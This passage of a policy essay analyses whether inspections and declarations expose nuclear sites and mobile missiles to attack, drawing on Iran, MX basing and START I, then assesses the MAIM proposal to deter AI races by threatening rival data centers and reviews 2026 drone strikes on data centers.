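| Syrian reactor, 2007 | No | Satellite images, stolen photographs | No inspections before the attack |
| Iraq, 1998 | Some of them | Satellites, spy planes, defectors | Spying well documented, use in targeting likely |
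| Natanz and Fordow, 2025 | Yes, but late | Exiles, years of surveillance | Accusations without public proof |
| Iranian sites, 2026 | Yes | Satellites, knowledge from 2025 | None public |

Declaring a site did not protect it when another government was determined to destroy it. But the attackers had other ways to find Osirak, Natanz and Fordow, so refusing inspections would probably not have saved them either. Syria refused to declare its reactor, and Israel bombed it within months of discovering what it was. Once the reactor was discovered, other governments concluded from its secrecy that it was dangerous.

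These cases cannot show whether hiding or declaring a site is safer in general, because they leave out any hidden site that was never found. The Syrian reactor is included only because it was discovered, and Iraq's undeclared sites were found only because Iraq lost a war and had to admit inspectors.

Inspected sites that nobody bombed are just as easy to overlook. If Iran's 22 facilities are 3% of the world's total, there are about 700, and almost none have been attacked. Most belong to countries that nobody wants to bomb, so their survival does not prove that inspection protects them. A fairer comparison is North Korea's Yongbyon reactor, which the United States considered bombing in 1994 while inspectors were in the country. The United States held back largely because it feared a war that would devastate South Korea.

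Suspicion also distorts the comparison, because governments that feared an Iranian bomb both pressed for more inspections and prepared to attack. Inspectors would therefore have spent a lot of time at the sites that were later bombed even if they had given the attackers no information. The records that could settle whether inspections helped the attackers, such as target files and intelligence reports, are mostly secret.

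The evidence is clearer on what happened after the bombing. Inspectors lost access to Iraq for almost four years after 1998, and they have been unable to enter Iran's bombed plants for nearly 18 months. In both cases, the attackers then had less reliable information about the programs they feared.

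## Treaties that counted mobile missiles without revealing where they were

A mobile missile launcher, unlike a nuclear plant, can be many miles away an hour after inspectors leave. American and Soviet negotiators took advantage of this by having each side declare how many mobile missiles it had and where it based them in peacetime, while leaving it free to scatter them in a crisis. Both states also had thousands of other warheads, so the same rules would put a state with only twenty missiles in much more danger.

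### Why inspections can prevent an agreement

Two rivals can both save money by limiting their weapons, but they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the obstacle is the other information inspectors would gain, since someone who checks a base for banned weapons may also find out how to attack it. Fear of cheating does not fully explain why such agreements are rare, because a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors go wherever they liked.

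In their model, one state may try to build a new weapon, which its rival wants to prevent. In each period, the rival either attacks or offers terms for settling their dispute. An "attack" can also mean sanctions or an arms race, since these are costly too. The first state decides whether to admit monitors and whether to pay for an attempt to build the weapon, which may fail. Monitors make the rival more likely to detect an attempt, but what they see may also help the rival in a war.

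A deal must meet a transparency requirement, meaning that the chance of detection must be high enough to make secret cheating unprofitable:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the two states save by keeping the deal instead of ending it in punishment. G is what the cheater gains by getting the weapon instead of being punished, k is the cost of an attempt, and δ is the weight the states give to the next period relative to this one. The left side is the most a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

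The deal must also meet a security requirement. Peace must be worth enough to give the rival at least what it could get by attacking with the monitors' information, and the other state at least what it could get by expelling the monitors and arming openly. An agreement with monitors is possible only if some level of monitoring meets both requirements.

Some invented figures show how little room there can be for a deal. Suppose lasting peace is worth 10 to the two states together. War would give the rival 6 and the other state 3, or 7 if the other state had its new weapon. Each attempt to build the weapon reduces that state's payoff by 0.1 and has a 20% chance of success, and δ is 0.9. The rival then needs at least a 61% chance of detecting an attempt. But if the monitors' information raised the rival's value for war from 6 to more than about 6.3, no deal would be possible, however well the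 monitors could detect cheating. If they learned nothing of military use beyond whether the state was cheating, the model would always allow a deal, even over a decisive weapon.

Coe and Vaynman test this on three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without any inspections, because spies could easily spot a battleship that took years to build. They failed to limit armies or air forces. Factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to making bombers, so governments would have needed inspectors to check compliance. Britain refused inspections, partly because the Admiralty had let some stocks of war material run dangerously low and depended on other countries not knowing about what its First Lord called the "bareness of the cupboard".

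In Iraq, inspections endangered Saddam Hussein himself. Captured recordings show him and his officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest demands would threaten the regime.

In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realized it could not safely accept them itself. Those talks failed, but by 1987 negotiators had settled on narrower inspections for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. At one Soviet missile factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

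The INF case fits the theory, but Soviet political leaders may also have been more willing to see the risk of inspections as small because they already wanted an agreement. They accepted inspections after deciding that their generals' objections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting military power. The three arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that share does not measure how much of the spending better inspection methods could have prevented.

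### The MX plan: 200 missiles in 4,600 shelters

In September 1979 President Jimmy Carter announced a plan to protect 200 MX missiles, a large new type with ten warheads each, by moving them among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah. The United States intended to show the Soviet Union how many missiles there were while hiding which shelters held them.

Each missile would have its own cluster of 23 shelters, concrete tubes buried under five feet of earth. Crews would move the missile perhaps once every six months, according to Medalia's *Assessing the Options for Preserving ICBM Survivability* (1981). The transporter would stop at every shelter in the cluster, where it could drop off or pick up either the missile or a dummy. Each dummy was a 500,000-pound arch of steel and concrete, built to match the weight and other detectable features of a missile on its launcher.

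The Soviets would begin counting at a single assembly area, where satellites could watch crews put the missiles together. The missiles would then travel slowly along a special road, and crews would block the entrance to each cluster with a mound of earth that took at least a day to move. The transporters were too heavy to leave the road, so the United States could not secretly add a second missile to a cluster.

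At least once a year, crews would also dig the earth off each shelter's roof and remove two covers so that satellite photographs could confirm that the cluster held no more than one missile. The photographs might also show which shelter held the missile, but crews could then move it without changing the count. They could move all 200 missiles to different shelters in about nine hours, according to *The MX Weapon System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress.

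The auditors thought the roof openings were probably unnecessary because the controlled entrance should already prevent cheating. The Air Force put the cost at about $1 billion for the additional verification features, which the Pentagon hoped would set a precedent for checking Soviet mobile missiles.

The shelters were supposed to make an attack require too many Soviet warheads. Without them, Medalia calculates, the Soviet Union could use 1,052 warheads, one for each American silo, to destroy most of the 2,152 warheads on American land-based missiles. With the MX in its shelters, the Soviet Union would need 5,452 warheads to attack 3,552 American ones.

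The table shows how many MX missiles would survive on average if each Soviet warhead had an 85% chance of destroying the shelter it was aimed at. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that the United States would need the larger shelter systems by 1990 and 1995 if no treaty limited Soviet warheads.

| Shelters | MX missiles | Soviet warheads used | Does the attacker know which shelters are full? | Missiles left |
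|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,600 | 200 | 400 | Yes | 4.5 |
| 4,600 | 200 | 2,700 | No | 100 |
| 4,600 | 200 | 7,000 | No | 17 |
| 8,250 | 360 | 7,000 | No | 100 |
| 12,500 | 550 | 12,000 | No | 101 |

If Soviet analysts found one reliable difference between a missile and a dummy, such as heat, 400 warheads aimed using it would do more damage than 7,000 fired without it. Supporters of the plan answered that Soviet leaders could never be sure enough of such a discovery to risk their country on it.

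The plan also depended on limiting Soviet warheads. The United States had designed it around SALT II, a 1979 treaty that the Senate never ratified. Critics pointed out that the Soviet Union could count the shelters and would always know whether it had enough warheads to destroy them, while the United States could only estimate the number of Soviet warheads. Hiding the missiles would protect them only as long as the United States could build shelters faster than the Soviet Union built warheads.

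President Ronald Reagan canceled the shelters on October 2, 1981. He had criticized the plan during his campaign, apparently because of its cost, complexity and effects on the region. The auditors reported that the system, with about 9,000 miles of roads, was estimated to cost about $34 billion in 1978 dollars, or $70 billion with expected inflation. In May 1981 the Mormon Church, to which more than 70% of Utah's people belonged, objected to the strain on water supplies, the influx of workers and the destruction that an attack would bring.

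Reagan decided to put at least 100 MX missiles in strengthened silos. Medalia's *The MX Basing Debate* (1981) reports that the administration considered this a temporary measure to allow time for a better solution. The shelter plan failed mainly because of its size, so nobody learned whether the dummies would have fooled Soviet satellites.

### How START I counted launchers that could move

The Soviet Union began deploying the Topol, a road-mobile intercontinental missile that NATO called the SS-25, in 1985. It carried one warhead and could leave its garage for the surrounding forest. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the START I treaty in July 1991, limiting each side to 6,000 warheads on deployed missiles and bombers. Up to 1,100 of those warheads could be on mobile intercontinental missiles, according to the US State Department's *START Treaty*.

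Each road-mobile launcher was based in a restricted area of no more than five square kilometers, which could hold up to ten launchers. The garages there could not have room for more launchers than the owner had declared, so the owner could not hide extra launchers in spare garages. A deployment area of up to 125,000 square kilometers surrounded each base. Launchers could move routinely within it, but they could leave it only to relocate or to disperse in a crisis.

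The two sides exchanged lists of their missiles and launchers and notified each other of changes. Under the US State Department's *Notification Protocol*, a notification about a mobile missile gave the missile's serial number, its new location and the date of the change. When a change affected a base or deployment area, the notification included the coordinates of that base or area. Neither side had to report where a launcher was from hour to hour.

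American monitors also watched the gate of the factory at Votkinsk, near the Urals, where the Soviet Union assembled the Topol. They arrived in 1988 under the INF Treaty, because part of the permitted Topol closely resembled part of a banned missile, and they stayed under START I. They could check any departing vehicle large enough to carry a missile, which gave the United States an independent count of new missiles before they spread across the country.

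The missiles' serial numbers, called unique identifiers, let inspectors link missiles at the bases to the factory count. Inspectors could check the number on a missile against the declared list. An unlisted number would be evidence of cheating, and the host could not satisfy two inspections by driving the same missile from one base to another.

Each side could ask the other up to seven times a year to display the launchers in restricted areas chosen by the requesting side. The other side then had 12 hours to open the garage roofs and park the launchers beside the garages or halfway out of them. The launchers had to stay there until 18 hours after the request so that satellites could count them. Each request could cover only one base and no more than a tenth of the country's deployed road-mobile launchers, so an attacker could not use it to expose the whole force.

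| Rule | What the other side learned | What it could not infer in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted areas | Where launchers were based and how many belonged there | Whether they were still there |
| Deployment areas | The region used for routine movements | Where in the region a launcher was, or whether it had left |
| Notifications | Changes in numbers and bases | What had moved since the last notification |
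| Monitoring at Votkinsk | How many new mobile missiles left the factory | Where the missiles were now |
| Unique identifiers | Whether an inspected missile was on the declared list | Where any other missile was |
| Displays on request | How many launchers were at one base for a few hours | Where the launchers went afterward |

Negotiators also had to consider spare missiles, because a crew that had fired one missile might load another. The *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty I (START I)* therefore limited each side to 30 vehicles for carrying and loading them, with no more than two for each type of missile in a deployment area.

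The most important protection was the right to stop cooperating in an emergency. Either government could begin an "operational dispersal" of any length, during which it could send out all its launchers and suspend inspections, displays and most notifications. The other side would still know how many launchers there were, but its information about their locations would quickly go out of date. Data centers cannot be protected this way because they cannot move.

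Once the launchers had spread out, an attacker could not destroy them by bombing the whole area. By Glaser and Fetter's figures, covering one deployment area of the maximum size would take roughly 10,000 one-megaton bombs, more than the 6,000 warheads each side was allowed. An attacker could do better by watching the roads, but would then have to find each launcher.

The launchers were in much greater danger before they left, because one such bomb could wreck everything in a compact restricted area. The physicist Art Hobson calculated that a single missile submarine, attacking with little warning, could threaten 500 SS-25s bunched at known garrisons. He considered mobile missiles stabilizing only if they were spread randomly over large areas. If the launchers had half an hour to drive off in any direction, an attacker would need about 40 bombs per launcher to be sure of hitting it.

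The treaty was only partly responsible for this danger. Satellites could photograph large garages whether or not Moscow declared them, so the coordinates probably gave American planners little new information. But the treaty barred the Soviet Union from permanently basing its launchers at undeclared sites. Moscow accepted more exposure to a surprise attack in exchange for limits on American weapons, and relied on having enough warning to disperse its launchers.

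### What New START kept, and what ended in 2026

New START, which took effect in February 2011, kept START I's data exchanges, notifications and inspections, and extended unique identifiers to silo missiles, submarine missiles and bombers. It limited deployed warheads to 1,550 but set no separate cap for mobile missiles. The American monitors had left Votkinsk when START I expired in December 2009. Under the new treaty, Russia instead gave 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuel missile left the factory.

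Critics thought this gave up too much. New Paradigms Forum's *Does “New START” Fumble Reloads and Rail-Mobile ICBMs?* objects that the treaty counted a mobile launcher but did not limit the spare missiles that could travel with it. The limits did have this gap, but it affected what the United States knew less, because Russia still had to declare its spare missiles and report when they moved.

On-site inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process in February 2023. The United States then withheld its own data.

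New START expired on February 5, 2026, ending the last binding limits on the two largest nuclear arsenals, along with the legal duties to exchange data, admit inspectors and leave each other's monitoring satellites alone. Most of the cooperation had ended three years earlier. Each side still has its satellites, which can count silos and submarines fairly well but cannot read the serial numbers of mobile missiles in forests.

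### Why the same rules would be harder on a small force

A superpower at the START I limit could lose all 1,100 of its mobile warheads and still have 4,900 others, many of them on submarines at sea. It could therefore accept the risk of telling its rival where its garages were. A state whose only nuclear weapons are on 20 mobile launchers has no such reserve. Under START I's rules, it could keep all 20 launchers in two restricted areas, where a surprise attack with two large bombs might destroy them.

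Such a state could use more bases and keep some launchers on the road at all times, but that would cost more and increase the risk of accidents. It might also lack space. North Korea is slightly smaller than the largest deployment area that START I allowed.

Cheating also matters more when numbers are small. Twenty hidden missiles would have added little to a Soviet force with thousands of warheads, but they would double a force of 20. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because cheating would change the balance of power less. If a treaty limited a small state to very few missiles, its rival would want closer inspections, and the small state would have more to lose from them.

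This supports the Chinese argument that rules written for American and Russian forces would weaken a deterrent that depends on concealment. But a small state could accept some of those rules and refuse others. It could let monitors at a factory gate count the missiles it was building, since they would not learn where it kept them, but refuse to list its missile garages, because the list would give an attacker its first targets.

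## The proposal to deter an AI race by threatening data centers

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) sets out a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organization. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data. They expect states to sabotage any rival project that seems close to superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and they think governments can turn this danger into stable deterrence. A state can deter a rival's AI project by threatening to sabotage it only if the project stays vulnerable, unlike each side's mobile missiles, which START I left hard to destroy in a war.

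### Why a rival would attack

The proposal is based on the view that a rival's superintelligence would be dangerous whether or not the rival could control it. A government that kept control might use it to invent weapons that no other state could counter. Other possibilities include finding submarines at sea and pinpointing mobile launchers, which would take away the main protection of small nuclear forces. If the government lost control, the AI might threaten every country, including its own.

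The danger could also arrive quickly. Hendrycks and his coauthors use "intelligence recursion" to mean AI research that AI systems carry out entirely by themselves. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI running at once, each doing world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year. If one state reached this point six months before another, it would make five years' worth of progress in the meantime.

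Critics doubt that such a gap would open. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, noted in April 2025 that China was about six months behind the United States and could very likely steal an American model. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and unevenly across fields, and many of its benefits to take years to reach factories and armies. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one, and that governments cannot base their security on the hope that it won't. The disagreement is mainly about how much AI can speed up AI research, which nobody yet knows.

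Some people who doubt that AI will bring dominance still want to prepare for possible strikes on data centers. In August 2026 the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) concluded that building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches humans at most cognitive tasks, would not automatically make a state dominant. A week later Jacob Stokes, who works there, said American agencies should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures against China, including military strikes on its data centers. The blogger ludditus, in *Quick Luddite Notes*, quotes the South China Morning Post's account of Stokes's remarks. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an automatically generated entry in an AI incident monitor, says critics widely called the idea reckless.

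### From spying to missiles

Hendrycks and colleagues rank the possible attacks by severity on an escalation ladder. The last column of the table is an inference about what the project's owner would have left after each step.

| Step | What the rival does | What the owner still has |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spies on developers' communications, devices and facilities | Everything, though its methods may no longer be secret |
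| Covert sabotage | Steals weights or secretly degrades training | Its buildings and most of its chips, but perhaps a model it cannot trust |
| Overt cyberattack | Openly disrupts data centers or their power plants, or deletes code | Most of its chips, and any copies stored elsewhere |
| Physical attack | Strikes data centers or their power plants | Its other sites, and any copies stored elsewhere |
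| Broader hostilities | Attacks many data centers or threatens targets unrelated to AI | Depends on how far the war spreads |

According to the proposal, physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, since spies and hackers could do enough damage. To keep the standoff stable, governments would explain to each other what each step meant, so that nobody mistook a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They would keep large stocks of chips away from terrorists and rogue states. They would also agree not to fortify data centers, because even a rumor of fortification could suggest that a state was preparing to build superintelligence alone.

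The proposal also calls for large data centers in remote areas, just as the superpowers put missile silos far from major cities. This would save lives in an attack. It would also make an attack easier to order, since a government may be less reluctant to bomb a building in a desert than one in a suburb. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists remote siting among the policies for people who want MAIM to work, partly because it would make sabotage less likely to cause escalation. An owner who mainly wanted to protect the data center would have less reason to build it there.

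The threat of sabotage is also supposed to make states more open. A government could demand to inspect a rival's AI project, saying that it would otherwise have only espionage to judge it by. Inspectors could then distinguish a dangerous project from a data center that only runs services for consumers, which the government would leave alone. Hendrycks and his coauthors compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which later put Eisenhower's idea of mutual overflights into practice. They also suggest that AI systems could one day inspect a site's code and report only whether the site was following the rules.

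Under MAIM, an inspector that revealed only whether a site was following the rules might not solve Coe and Vaynman's problem, in which monitors learn things that help an attacker. A report of a violation would show the rival which building to disable and when. The owner of a site that was following the rules would have much less to fear.

### Retaliation and prevention

A missile that survives an attack can retaliate, but a surviving data center can only continue the project.

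Suppose an attack destroys 80% of a state's 20 missiles. The remaining four could destroy four of the attacker's cities. If the same attack destroys 80% of the state's compute, a training run that would have taken three months on all the chips would take 15 months on the remaining fifth, assuming those chips could work together. An attack that would be disastrous against nuclear weapons might therefore be worthwhile against data centers, unless the victim retaliated with conventional forces or nuclear weapons.

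Survivability therefore has opposite effects on nuclear deterrence and MAIM. Wohlstetter wanted both superpowers to protect their nuclear forces so that neither had a reason to strike first. Hiding, hardening or dispersing data centers would weaken MAIM, because a state that could not stop its rival's AI project could not deter the rival by threatening to do so.

Hendrycks and his coauthors compare their rule against fortification to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the superpowers limited their defenses against each other's missiles. That treaty left their populations exposed but let both sides keep hiding and hardening the missiles they would retaliate with. MAIM, by contrast, would have each state leave the AI project it was trying to complete exposed to attack.

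They doubt that a state could protect a large AI project anyway. By their estimate, putting one deep underground would make construction take three to five times longer and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The owner would struggle to cool the site or add more chips later, and hackers and disloyal staff could still get in. A rival would also have years to sabotage the construction, and a reason to attack early if it thought it could not attack the finished site.

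Mazarr, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, objects that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of Cold War deterrence. He argues that peace depended on neither side being able to carry out a successful first strike, while MAIM would make first strikes a standing policy. He recommends that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He also recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening American AI infrastructure so that breaking the promise would gain little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the AI industry more resilient.

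Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is preemption, like American action against Iran's nuclear program, so critics should not judge it by the standards of retaliation. MAIM does not require the victim to know who attacked, because a state can fear sabotage without knowing which rival will carry it out.

This clarifies how MAIM is supposed to work, but it also means the long peace between nuclear powers is no evidence that MAIM would keep the peace. The comparison with Iran fits better and is less reassuring. Eight months after bombing Iran's enrichment plants, Israel and the United States were at war with Iran again. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States and China both have them.

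### Deciding when a project has gone too far

A missile launch is a clear event, and the country under attack usually knows who launched it. AI development has no equivalent event, and Wildeford and Delaney warn that a state could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of them alarming enough to justify an attack.

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, makes a related objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Governments can watch a rival's chips and data centers, but these may be poor measures of its progress. If China were stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, Washington might mistake this for a rush to superintelligence and sabotage it. Governments could also miss real progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model developed far more cheaply than leading American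 ones, partly through better algorithms. Senior American officials said it had surprised them.

Arnold sees three further problems. A breakthrough might come faster than spies could report it. Many laboratories, some working at several sites, would be hard to watch at once. And a rival's spies might steal a laboratory's methods while checking its progress, so the laboratory could not tell whether the spies were helping to enforce restraint or trying to win the race.

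Hendrycks and Khoja answer that they have named a clear trigger, which is a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without human help. They note that in most projections this process takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also think vague threats can work. American generals have suggested that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and nobody has tested how destructive an attack would have to be.

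That example also counts against MAIM. If fear of an American nuclear response discourages cyberattacks on the power grid, it might also discourage China from attacking an American data center or the power plant that supplies it.

The trigger is hard to see from outside because the same kinds of chips in the same buildings can handle consumers' requests and run automated research. The shift from AI-assisted research to research that AI does alone may also be gradual. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that the work of AI coding agents arguably already shows the early stages of AI accelerating its own development.

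Hendrycks and Khoja point out that poor information would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. But a policy of sabotage would make some mistakes more dangerous, because a government that misread a rival's project would be more likely to attack it. The threat would also give the rival a reason to hide its progress. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) imagine a state whose opponent has begun to conceal its work. The state fires missiles at a data center because it wrongly believes the opponent is training its most advanced AI there. Doubt protects a small nuclear force because an attacker fears the missiles it might fail to destroy, but under MAIM, doubt about what a data center is being used for might provoke an attack.

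### Whether sabotage would work

An attacked state might rebuild or move its training elsewhere. Wildeford and Delaney consider this one of the main differences from nuclear weapons, whose effects are much more certain. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, argued in an earlier critique that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja have fewer targets in mind, because the most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in very large data centers. A state might be able to interrupt one such project even if it couldn't disable its rival's whole AI industry.

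The RAND critics also say that the threat might not deter a determined state. Such a state would lose about as much by giving up its project as by continuing and having a rival sabotage it, so it may as well continue.

Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence is worth 100 to the state building it, and that successful sabotage would cost that state 5 in wasted effort. It should then keep building unless sabotage is more than about 95% likely to succeed (100 ÷ 105). If successful sabotage would also start a war costing that state another 100, about a 49% chance of success would be enough to deter it (100 ÷ 205). But the state making the threat would suffer in that war too, so its rival might not believe the threat.

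Nuclear retaliation can deter at much lower odds than sabotage alone because it does far more damage. Healey's rule that a 5% chance of American retaliation would deter the Russians makes sense if they would lose about 19 times as much from retaliation as they could gain by attacking.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful even when it fails to deter. A state under pressure might choose a less dangerous method than full automation of its research. It might have to divert money from development to protection. If it fortified its sites and refused to negotiate, its rivals would learn how determined it was. These reasonable benefits support using sabotage to slow a race, but they do not show that the race would settle into a stable standoff.

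Delaney roughly estimates the chance that MAIM will slow American development by at least six months. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will attack and cause a delay of at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying the three gives about 25%. The inputs are one analyst's guesses, but because all three things have to happen, even an 80% chance of each would give only about 51%.

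Better defenses against hackers could make MAIM more dangerous. Laboratories may soon use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, the standoff would depend on threats to fire missiles. States would then have few milder steps to take before a missile strike.

### The risk of preventive war

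A preventive war is one a state starts because it expects to be in a weaker position later. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash examine what might push governments toward such a war as AGI approaches. They consider it much less likely than Hendrycks and his coauthors do. According to RAND's English summary of the research, *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty could make preventive war more or less likely. Leaders who do not know what AGI will do may fear it more, but they may also be unwilling to take a great risk over a danger whose size and timing are unclear.

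Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. But leaders might accept a risk of nuclear war, as Kennedy did over the missiles in Cuba, if they could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

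Hendrycks and Khoja use the danger of war as an argument for their proposal, MAIM. They say escalation is unavoidable if states act rationally but don't cooperate. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. MAIM would give it less violent ways to act and give its rivals reasons to negotiate before it acted.

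This argument is strongest if a government has already decided that it cannot tolerate a rival's superintelligence, and weaker if the government is undecided, because officials who spend years preparing to attack data centers may come to treat an attack as a normal option. Mazarr sees little sign that either the US or Chinese government thinks it is approaching sudden defeat. If he is right, announcing MAIM could create some of the fear it is supposed to manage.

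### Whether the leader or the trailing power is more exposed

The threat applies to whichever state is ahead. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang imagine Beijing in the lead and the United States considering how to respond. Most of their critics assume that the United States leads and China threatens to attack. Delaney adds that Russia may have more reason to attack than China, which can still hope to compete.

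The leader is the more likely target because its project is closest to superintelligence. It may also have the largest and most conspicuous sites. Rivals have less reason to attack a trailing power, but an attack could more easily destroy all of its capacity. If the leader has ten data centers and the trailing power has two, all of equal size, destroying two would eliminate a fifth of the leader's capacity or all of the trailing power's. The leader's advantage would be smaller if its most advanced training depended on a single site.

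This difference also affects whose threats are believable. If the trailing power attacked one of the leader's ten sites, the leader could destroy both of the trailing power's sites in return. A trailing power that hoped to catch up would have to take that risk seriously. A state with almost no AI industry would have little to lose in such an exchange, although it would still have to fear other kinds of retaliation.

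A trailing power that is catching up quickly may be in the worst position, because its rival might begin to see it as dangerous while it still has only a few sites. China's nuclear program was in a similar position in the early 1960s, when, as Hendrycks and his coauthors note, American officials considered crippling it. A trailing power at this stage would have a strong reason to spread its chips among more sites or hide them, but MAIM depends on it doing neither.

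Training one model across many separate sites is harder than training it in one place, because the chips have to exchange large amounts of data, but more developers may be able to do it as methods improve. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore think MAIM could delay progress but not stop it permanently. Better algorithms and chips would eventually let a state surpass today's most advanced models without a huge data center.

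Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is temporary. They want it to delay the most dangerous projects for some years, until states can build a verification system that depends less on sabotage. A comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article defends the proposal and suggests that states might agree to keep their compute concentrated even when they no longer needed to. Such an agreement would be riskier for the trailing power. START I let a country scatter its launchers when it feared an attack, but a state that had promised to keep its chips in two known places would have no similar option.

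### What sabotage cannot undo

A model's weights can survive an attack on a data center even if training is unfinished, because developers regularly save copies. If they keep a recent copy at another site, they lose only the work done since it was saved and the time it takes to find enough other chips.

Losing chips after training would still limit how many copies of the model could run. Suppose the owner has the 10,000 AI researchers that Hendrycks and his coauthors imagine, each working at 100 times human speed. Together they do the work of a million people. If an attacker destroys three quarters of the chips, 2,500 copies can still run, each as capable as before, doing the work of 250,000 people. The attack slows the research considerably but doesn't return the owner to where it was before it had the model.

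The attacker also couldn't be sure of having destroyed every copy of the model. Inspectors have lost track of Iran's enriched uranium even though it is heavy, radioactive and hard to replace, and copies of a model would be harder to track because its owner can make another in minutes or hours. An attacker who wanted to eliminate the model would have to keep the owner from getting enough chips to run it, perhaps for years.

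Copying the weights might not repair the damage from secret tampering, because the owner might copy the damaged weights too. Delaney suggests that China could insert malicious code into an American training project, or merely claim to have done so. American commanders might then be afraid to use the model. But if the developers had an earlier copy they trusted, they could return to it and lose only the later work.

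Stealing a model leaves the owner with the original but ends its monopoly. The comment defending MAIM counts theft as a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two states. For a trailing power, theft could be much safer than an attack, but it might not be enough, because the thief would also need chips. Delaney notes that China's shortage of compute could keep it behind even if it had the same models as the United States.

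Better protection for weights could therefore make a physical attack more likely, by closing off the easier way to catch up. Delaney says people who favor MAIM might not want laboratories to adopt the highest level of cybersecurity, since rivals would then find it harder to monitor the laboratories' work or interrupt it without missiles. But Hendrycks and colleagues propose stronger security to keep powerful models away from terrorists. A laboratory would find it difficult to keep out terrorists while remaining open to foreign intelligence services, and nobody could recall the copies if terrorists stole them.

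Copying also affects when a government would want to attack. An attack before training is complete can delay the model, but a later one can only limit how many copies run, and by then the owner may be able to use the model to defend itself. Mazarr warns that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could block the attack altogether. A government that took MAIM seriously would therefore be under pressure to attack before the model was finished, when it would have the least evidence of what the model could do.

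## Data centers attacked in the Gulf, Ukraine and Russia in 2026

Threats against data centers were mostly theoretical until March 1, 2026, when Iranian drones hit two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates. In September Russia attacked data centers in Kyiv, and in October Ukraine hit at least five in Russia, including two that housed AI supercomputers. The attackers had little trouble finding the buildings but often knew much less about what was running inside. The owners saved most of the data.

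### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

Drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites before sunrise, a day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third AWS site in Bahrain. AWS rents computing power and storage to other organizations, and banks, businesses and consumers across the region lost digital services. Nobody had used physical weapons against public cloud infrastructure before, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defense institute RUSI.

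Besides the damage from the explosions, the drones disrupted the power supply and set off fire-suppression systems, which caused water damage, according to Amazon's notices to customers cited in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. An attacker can therefore disable a hall full of chips without hitting the chips.

In September Amazon announced that it was "unable to restore access to the resources and data" stored only at two of the three facilities. *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*, an explainer from the independent Russian news outlet Meduza, counts the losses by availability zone, a group of one or more data centers that is supposed to keep working if another group fails. By that count, customers permanently lost data in one of the three UAE zones and every zone in Bahrain. Amazon was still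 trying to recover data from the other two UAE zones six months after the attack, but most customers had already resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy.

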